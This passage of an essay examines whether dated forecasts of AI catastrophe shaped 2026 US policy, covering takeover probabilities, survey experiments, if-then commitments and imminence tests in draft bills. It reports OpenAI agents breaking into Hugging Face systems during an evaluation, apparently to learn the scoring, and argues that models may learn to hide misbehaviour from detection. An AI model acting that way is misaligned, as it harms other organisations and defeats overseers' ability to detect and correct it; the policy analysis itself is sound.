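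Christiano then clarified the vague part of his warning. He said that if development continued as fast as possible, the risk over three years was "something like a coin flip", and that he thought there was already meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that a week later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Patel (2026) adds in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year unless developers slowed down.

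A 50% chance over three years works out to about 21% a year if the yearly risk is constant. Christiano's 10% for the first year is lower, which fits his remark that much of the risk comes later. The two figures rest on slightly different assumptions, though, because he put the first-year risk significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

This warning is better constructed than a bare date because it includes a window, a probability for a shorter period and a condition. Christiano also proposed that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thought would take months at least, and possibly six to 12. He admitted that few people shared this view.

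Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, called the lectures an alarm bell and noted that Hinton also thought superintelligence was closer than he had once believed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz urged people to read or listen to the whole interview. But he had worried about AI for years, so his praise doesn't show that the window persuaded anyone new. It is too early to know whether the window changed what any government does.

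### An experiment that varied the year

One experiment has directly tested whether a nearer date makes people more worried about AI. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in AI and robotics to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no timeline.

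All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

According to its abstract, UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that shorter AI timelines generally did not increase worry about jobs or support for the policies studied. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those groups were more worried about unemployment than the control group but wanted the same policies.

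UC Merced's own article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), contradicts itself. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 group was significantly more worried. Only the second statement matches the study's abstract.

The 2060 result is surprising, and Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible. That is plausible, since many people in early 2024 would have doubted that AI would replace nurses within two years. But chance could also explain it. If the dates had no effect, comparing three groups with a control group would still produce at least one significant difference up to 14% of the time, and the experiment measured several outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely. A significant result for 2060 and none for 2026 also doesn't show that those two groups differed.

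The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. A larger shift in policy views would probably have shown up.

A more serious problem is that people mostly did not believe the dates. Those who read the forecasts barely changed their own estimates of when AI would take jobs. The experiment therefore shows that telling people a date did not move them, but not what they would do if they believed it. The control group also seems to have read no forecast. To test an undated warning directly, researchers would need a group that read the same forecast with the year removed.

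The subject was unemployment, which people may treat very differently from a catastrophe. A worker who expects to lose a job can retrain or save money, and may not see why the government should pay everyone an income. The fieldwork also predated the advances of 2025 and 2026. Someone who read a forecast about 2030 in March 2024 had probably used a chatbot that made obvious mistakes, and the same forecast might be easier to believe now.

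Newer experiments haven't filled the gap. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some respondents, chosen at random, saw an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced political statement about AI, automation and the economy. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one, which called the future uncertain, raised it by 4.0 points.

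But respondents who supported a policy rarely acted on that support. About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3% signed one when given the link. People who had read the optimistic or the balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign than people who had read nothing. Battiston and colleagues did not vary the date, so their results are not direct evidence about timing. The gap between willingness and signing does suggest caution about Menon and Zhang's measures, which recorded opinions, not actions.

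The experiment registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* ran in June 2026. It covers people's views on regulation and redistribution, and whether they choose to learn new skills. Its participants will have seen what recent AI can do. The registration includes no results.

### What came before government action in 2026

The American government acted on AI several times in 2026. The order of events is as follows:

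| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts the release of a new model, and the AI Futures Project moves its dates earlier |
| 5 May | Several developers agree to let the government test models before release |
| June | An executive order formalises testing before release |
| July | OpenAI agents break into another company's systems |
| 29 September | Six companies and President Trump sign a voluntary safety accord |
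| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 9–16 November | Christiano's lectures and interview, and the forecast that AI will probably replace human researchers in 2027 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 3 December | The White House sets deadlines for safety teams and outside auditors |

The first steps came before the July incident. They were the testing agreements of May and the executive order that followed, both described by the accounting firm EY. The administration had shelved an earlier draft of the order after officials and companies worried that it would hold back innovation. The final version was easier for industry to accept because it made review before release voluntary.

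In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that hundreds of agents had taken part, though they should have been isolated from each other. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Anthropic also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

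Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. This supports the thesis only if a date would have changed the executives' minds, and pressure to keep up with other developers is at least as likely to explain why they dismissed the warnings.

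The White House accord came the same day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Sacks treated the problem as largely solved, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

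Five weeks later, Democrats won control of Congress, starting in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the article argued that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

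In its lawsuit over the July break-in, California argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). In American law, harm can generally be foreseeable even if no one knew when it would happen. If the state wins, companies will have a reason to take undated warnings from their own staff more seriously, because a court could later ask why they did nothing.

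On 3 December the White House set a timetable for the accord. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Like the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's deadline for pandemic preparations, these are dates for the response, and setting them did not require a forecast of when a disaster would come.

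### Which of these causes mattered

The incidents are the most likely cause of the accord. Basu presents it as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and its wording supports that explanation. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Officials worried mainly about superintelligence in 2027 would probably have written something else. California would not have sued without the break-in.

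Visible capabilities are a better explanation for the steps in May and June, which the July incident can't have caused. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, mentions Anthropic's restricted release in April as part of the background to that summer's debate. When a company holds back its own product, officials have a reason to want to see it, with or without a forecast. The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the government must have been negotiating with the developers for some time before 5 May.

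Public opinion gave politicians a further motive. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the accord, which the Straits Times cites, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. The midterm elections were weeks away, and many communities were angry about data centres and electricity prices. The accord was a convenient answer because it required little and put the president beside the heads of the companies. But the poll came after two months of news about the incidents, so public opinion may have been mainly a way the incidents influenced the government.

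Dated forecasts have the weakest claim to having influenced these responses. The most alarming ones, from Christiano and from Lifland and colleagues, came six weeks after the accord. They could have influenced the December deadlines, but those deadlines carried out promises the companies had already made. *AI 2027* had been public for a year before the first federal step in May 2026, and its predicted dates had been getting later for most of that time.

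Even so, the scenario may have had effects that a list of events would not show. Vance had read it, and other officials may have recognised the July incident as the sort of thing it had warned about. Researchers had also spent years proposing outside audits and testing before release, so the White House had ideas ready when it wanted to act. Similarly, when a firm with Russian connections tried to buy Bergen Engines, Norwegian officials already had a legal framework to use because of an earlier, general warning.

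The causes are also hard to separate because more capable AI led to more serious incidents, forecasts with earlier dates and greater public concern, all within a few months. Events would have followed much the same sequence whether officials were reacting to one of these or to all of them. The evidence covers one government in one year, with no comparable government that received the forecasts but had no incidents to react to.

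It also offers little evidence about expensive measures, because the federal government adopted none. The accord is voluntary, and Trump promised more data centres on the same occasion. The financial incentives to continue are enormous. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

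A pause of the kind Christiano wants would be a much harder test of a dated warning than hiring an auditor. If Congress imposed one in 2027, supporters of dated warnings might credit his three-year window, but new incidents and a new majority in Congress could also explain the law.

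## How to warn about AI when the timing is unknown

Dated forecasts had little visible influence on what the American government did about AI in 2026, but people who warn of a danger still have to decide what to say about its timing. They can name a year, give a range with probabilities, give the chance within an official's own term, or name a trigger instead of a date. Nobody seems to have compared these approaches in an experiment about AI. The evidence on wording comes mostly from studies of the public in fields other than AI, while the bills and company policies described below concern officials and firms.

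These examples and their figures are only illustrations:

| Way to warn | Example |
|---|---|
| Name a year | "AI will escape human control in 2028." |
| Give a range with probabilities | "If nobody slows development, the chance that AI will escape human control is 10% by the end of 2027 and 50% by 2033." |
| Give the chance within a term | "There is a 20% chance of this before you leave office in January 2029, and the inspectors you need will take 15 months to hire and train." |
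| Name a trigger | "If tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get that help." |

### Naming a year

A warning that names a year is easy to remember and report. Browning's date drew television crews to New Madrid, and the scenario *AI 2027* reached a vice president. But in the only experiment that varied the year in an AI forecast, nearer dates generally did not make people more worried.

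The main weakness of naming a single year is that it will probably be wrong, even if the forecaster reasons well. It can also go out of date before anyone reads it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while his team was still working on the scenario. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

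A reliable date would help most with measures that nobody can keep up for long, such as a pause in AI development. A pause is hard to sustain because companies lose money throughout it and rivals who ignore it catch up. A one-year pause in 2027 would achieve much less if the dangerous systems were not coming until 2040. No forecaster can date them that precisely, so people who want a pause would do better to say which signs should start it.

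### A range with probabilities

The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. A median date alone tells an official much less than a probability by a set date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can match people at most mental work, by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. An official who hears only "2033" can't tell how likely AGI is within two years. If the yearly chance is constant, a median seven years away means an 18% chance within two years. If the forecast is instead a bell curve centred on 2033 with a standard deviation of two years, that chance is about 0.6%. An official might start an emergency programme in the first case and wait for ordinary legislation in the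 second.

The 25% figure removes most of this ambiguity. A constant yearly chance gives about 26% by the start of 2029, while the bell curve gives about 2%. Forecasters should therefore publish probabilities for at least two dates, including an early one.

In *AI Risk timelines* (2026), Greg Colbourn argued that when the whole world is at stake, warnings should lead with the date by which the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%, and governments should treat that date as their deadline. In January he thought it was the end of 2026. He is right that a median date is a poor deadline for preventing something irreversible. But even if these warnings are accurate, nine out of ten of the deadlines will pass without a catastrophe, and anyone who uses them should say so at the start.

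Commenters on the post raised more basic objections. One pointed out that the forecasts behind the 10% used tests such as school mathematics questions and an old video game, and that passing these does not make an AI dangerous. Another put the chance of AGI that year at no more than 10%, and the chance of doom if it came at no more than 10%, which implies a risk of at most 1%.

Most published figures give the chance that AI will reach a capability and leave the reader to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They also use different milestones. In August, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that, by January 2030, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The group's model gave about 70%, but he lowered the figure because the model seemed too confident. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated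 chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, while acknowledging that such guesses were unstable.

| Forecast | Milestone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, on a definition with four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
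| One forecaster at the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The choice of milestone matters in the dispute over 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but objects that METR's report on this doesn't address the next step, from excelling at AI research to excelling at everything else. An AI might manage the first and still lack the data it needs for the second. An official who hears an estimate of "35% to 65%" should therefore ask how much of it depends on that step.

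Probabilities seem to do little harm to trust, and they improved decisions in the road-salting experiment. But the public has few past forecasts about AI to learn from.

### The chance within a term of office

Officials can use a probability more easily if it covers the time they have to act. Christiano estimates about a 50% chance over three years if developers go as fast as possible. Assuming a constant rate, that implies about a 37% chance during a two-year term in the House of Representatives.

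The warner can then compare this period with the measure's lead time. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan U.S. House bill from July 2026, would give large AI developers a year to write and publish a safety framework. If the new Congress passed the same text at the end of March 2027, the duty would take effect 15 months into the term that began in January. By Christiano's figure, 25 of the 37 percentage points would fall before that date and 12 after it. If Congress took nine months longer, the duty would begin as the term ended.

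This calculation is rough. Christiano thought much of the risk would come later in the three years, and publishing a framework does not itself prevent anything. The lead time could also be longer than the bill implies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that the bill provides no money for the office that would license the evaluators.

There is no direct evidence that officials respond to the chance of a disaster during their own term. The flood experiments give a reason for doubt, because people see less danger when they are given the smaller probability for a short period. That matters less for a danger that some experts put at 20% a year than for a pandemic like COVID-19, which has a 7% chance of happening in a presidential term. The main weakness of a figure that covers only the current term is that it encourages officials to ignore whatever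 happens after they leave. For a measure with a long lead time, they should also see the probability for the years that the measure would cover.

### If-then commitments

People can warn of a catastrophe without arguing about its date by naming an event that should trigger action. For AI, the best-known version is the if-then commitment, which specifies the protections a developer must have ready if its model gains a particular ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

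His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire, reached when a model can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it must not release the model or even keep it, and it would probably have to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

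People can agree to this without agreeing on when such a model will exist. Those who expect it soon would expect the protections soon, while those who think it will never exist would think they were agreeing to little more than some tests. In a follow-up paper, Karnofsky (2024) considered which other abilities could serve as tripwires.

It is hard to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a real one with and without the model's help, which nobody could safely do. Researchers can give volunteers similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024 most tests only checked how well models answered questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does well on these tests may still be useless in a laboratory. One that does badly is probably harmless, but it may do better after more training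 or with better tools.

Developers can allow for this with a buffer, by adding protections when a model seems close to the tripwire. The Thames planners start building early for a similar reason. If protections take a year to build and the relevant ability doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated for the length of programming tasks, the ability will grow eightfold in the meantime. The developer would have to start building when the ability is at one-eighth of the dangerous level. A forecast is still useful to a company with a trigger, because the company has to decide how many security engineers to hire this year.

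### Thresholds in company policies

The three best-known developers had published frameworks of this kind by 2024. OpenAI's framework rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk and allowed release only if a model's risk was "medium" or below with protections in place. Anthropic's set safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Google DeepMind's listed critical capability levels but left the company to choose the protections case by case.

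In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. The company used a buffer around this trigger, acting before the evidence was clear. It could accept this precaution because it was still able to release the model.

The promise to stop has proved less durable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause whenever protections lagged behind its models, partly on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones set the pace of development. That may well be true, but an if-then commitment does little to bind a company that can rewrite the "then" just before it becomes hard to carry out. Bank regulators were similarly free to leave the capital buffer at zero.

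By late 2026, state lawmakers had adopted part of the idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in states such as California, New York and Illinois and in international approaches, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring large developers to state the thresholds they use, assess every frontier model against them and bring in a third party. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, subject to federal minimum requirements that officials have not yet written. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that everything in OpenAI's proposal for regulation depends on threshold definitions and assessors that mostly do not exist yet.

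People may also move a threshold once a model crosses it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as one requiring developers to pause if an AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour. Models have since met or nearly met these conditions, and the post concludes that companies should pause now. A sceptic could reply that "what looks like deceptive behaviour" was always a bad trigger because almost anything might satisfy it. Nobody can settle that dispute afterwards, which is a good reason to write the test down in advance.

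### How AI differs from the other hazards

Forecasters of earthquakes, pandemics and banking crises can count past events, though Parkfield had only six earthquakes to count. No AI system has ever taken power from people, so forecasters of an AI takeover have no past cases. The years without a takeover are not very reassuring, because the systems that worry experts are new or do not exist yet. This is deep uncertainty, and the precise percentages above are personal judgments or the results of models built on them.

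As with the AMOC, the hazard from AI depends on what people do after hearing the warning, so a warning should state whether it assumes that AI development will slow down. A warning about AI might also make things worse by prompting a race, which an earthquake warning would not do. An investor or a general who hears that superintelligence is two years away could decide to try to build it first.

Unlike astronomers who warn about asteroids, some people who warn about AI profit from it. When the head of an AI company calls its products dangerously powerful, the warning is also an advertisement. Even independent forecasters rely partly on what companies tell them. The AI Futures Project used surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their own work, though it thought their estimates were probably too high. Still, an interested party can be right. Todd found that when company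 leaders predicted a development within six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months instead would have done pretty well. Campaigners for a pause have interests too, such as donations and reputations, so officials should look for evidence that outsiders can check.

Finally, unlike a rising sea, the danger from AI may become harder to see as it grows. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that today's misbehaving models are "loud", meaning they cheat without hiding it well, but that developers can only train against the misbehaviour they detect, which mostly favours models that hide it better. If reports of models escaping their test environments fell next year, the models might have stopped trying or learned to try unobserved. A trigger that depends on visible harm might then never go off, whereas the World Bank's pandemic insurance did eventually pay.

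### Acting before the evidence is complete

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". According to its first edition, from January 2025, governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late to protect people. The February 2026 edition describes the same dilemma and notes that evidence about risks appears more slowly than new capabilities do.

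The 2025 edition describes two kinds of rule that may ease it. The first kind, which includes if-then commitments, requires protections when new evidence of danger appears. The second requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, only the first kind lets the developer go ahead.

In 2024 the newsletter Transformer described a related proposal from a group of prominent researchers for a blueprint that matches policy responses to possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a proven harm. Such a blueprint would save time after an incident, as ready-made ideas about auditing probably did in 2026. The dilemma would remain, because somebody would still have to decide how much evidence each response needs.

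### Imminence as a legal test

In 2026, American lawmakers considered how imminent a catastrophe must be before the government may stop an AI model. In June, Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Its confidential draft bill, which leaked in October, set a higher bar. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

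Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic admitted that the part overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

The FRONTIER Act would also require an imminent risk, but it would let the government act first and defend its decision afterwards. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. A six-month suspension would therefore need one renewal, and a 12-month suspension would need three. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

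An undated warning might never pass a legal test that requires "imminent" danger. A 50% chance of catastrophe over three years is only about 2% in any one month. If a judge thinks "imminent" means "likely within weeks", the government could lose the case every month until the catastrophe happens.

But judges don't have to read "imminent" that way. In toxic waste cases, American appeals courts have held that a danger can be imminent if the risk exists now, even if the harm would come much later. The FRONTIER Act seems to support this reading, since it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A stolen model that can help make a bioweapon is a present risk, even if no one knows when a terrorist will use it. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that a risk is imminent when a delay would probably leave too little time to prevent the harm. The test would then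 depend on lead time, which officials can usually estimate better than the date of the harm.

Lawmakers could also drop the requirement that harm be imminent. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes another bipartisan bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it judges capable of causing catastrophic harm. Officials would not have to predict when the harm would happen, but the power might cover many useful systems that could cause such harm if misused.

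It is reasonable to require that danger be imminent before the government shuts down a product that millions of people use. Requiring this for lesser duties would be a mistake, and the FRONTIER Act does not. Under the Act, outside evaluators of the largest developers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. They could do this without knowing when a catastrophe might happen, although their conclusion would depend heavily on their estimates.

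### The case against acting without a date

Critics of undated warnings make a strong argument that such warnings can support restrictions indefinitely, and that almost any restriction looks worthwhile if the imagined disaster is large enough. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development delayed medical advances that would prevent 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. The delay would lead to 600,000 deaths, but the pause would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely, so the argument would favour a pause on almost any assumption, and the same arithmetic could justify banning other technologies.

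Past caution has also looked excessive. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's models, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but a law freezing AI at GPT-2's level would have done a great deal. Restrictions can also protect large companies from small competitors and give officials power they may abuse.

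The best reply is to judge each measure separately and ask whether it would be worth having if dangerous AI came soon, came late or never came:

| Measure | Dangerous AI by 2028 | Dangerous AI around 2040 | No dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents within 72 hours | Useful | Useful | Still reveals ordinary security failures |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Useful if it starts now | Useful | Still protects trade secrets |
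| Licensed outside evaluators | Useful only if Congress acts quickly | Useful | Mostly a cost |
| A 12-month pause in 2027 | Possibly decisive | Useful only if researchers learn something lasting | A large cost |

These are rough judgments, but they show that the objection applies much more to a pause than to incident reports. A legislator who thinks all the forecasts are nonsense could still vote for better security.

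The reply has limits, because the measures that make sense on every timeline are mostly the cheap ones, and they may be too weak if Christiano is right. Supporters of a pause cannot defend it as a harmless precaution, so they need evidence that the danger is close or a trigger that both sides accept beforehand. They should also say what would end the pause. The FRONTIER Act requires its emergency orders to state the conditions for lifting them, and a government that wanted to keep a model switched off would have to produce a new finding every 90 days.
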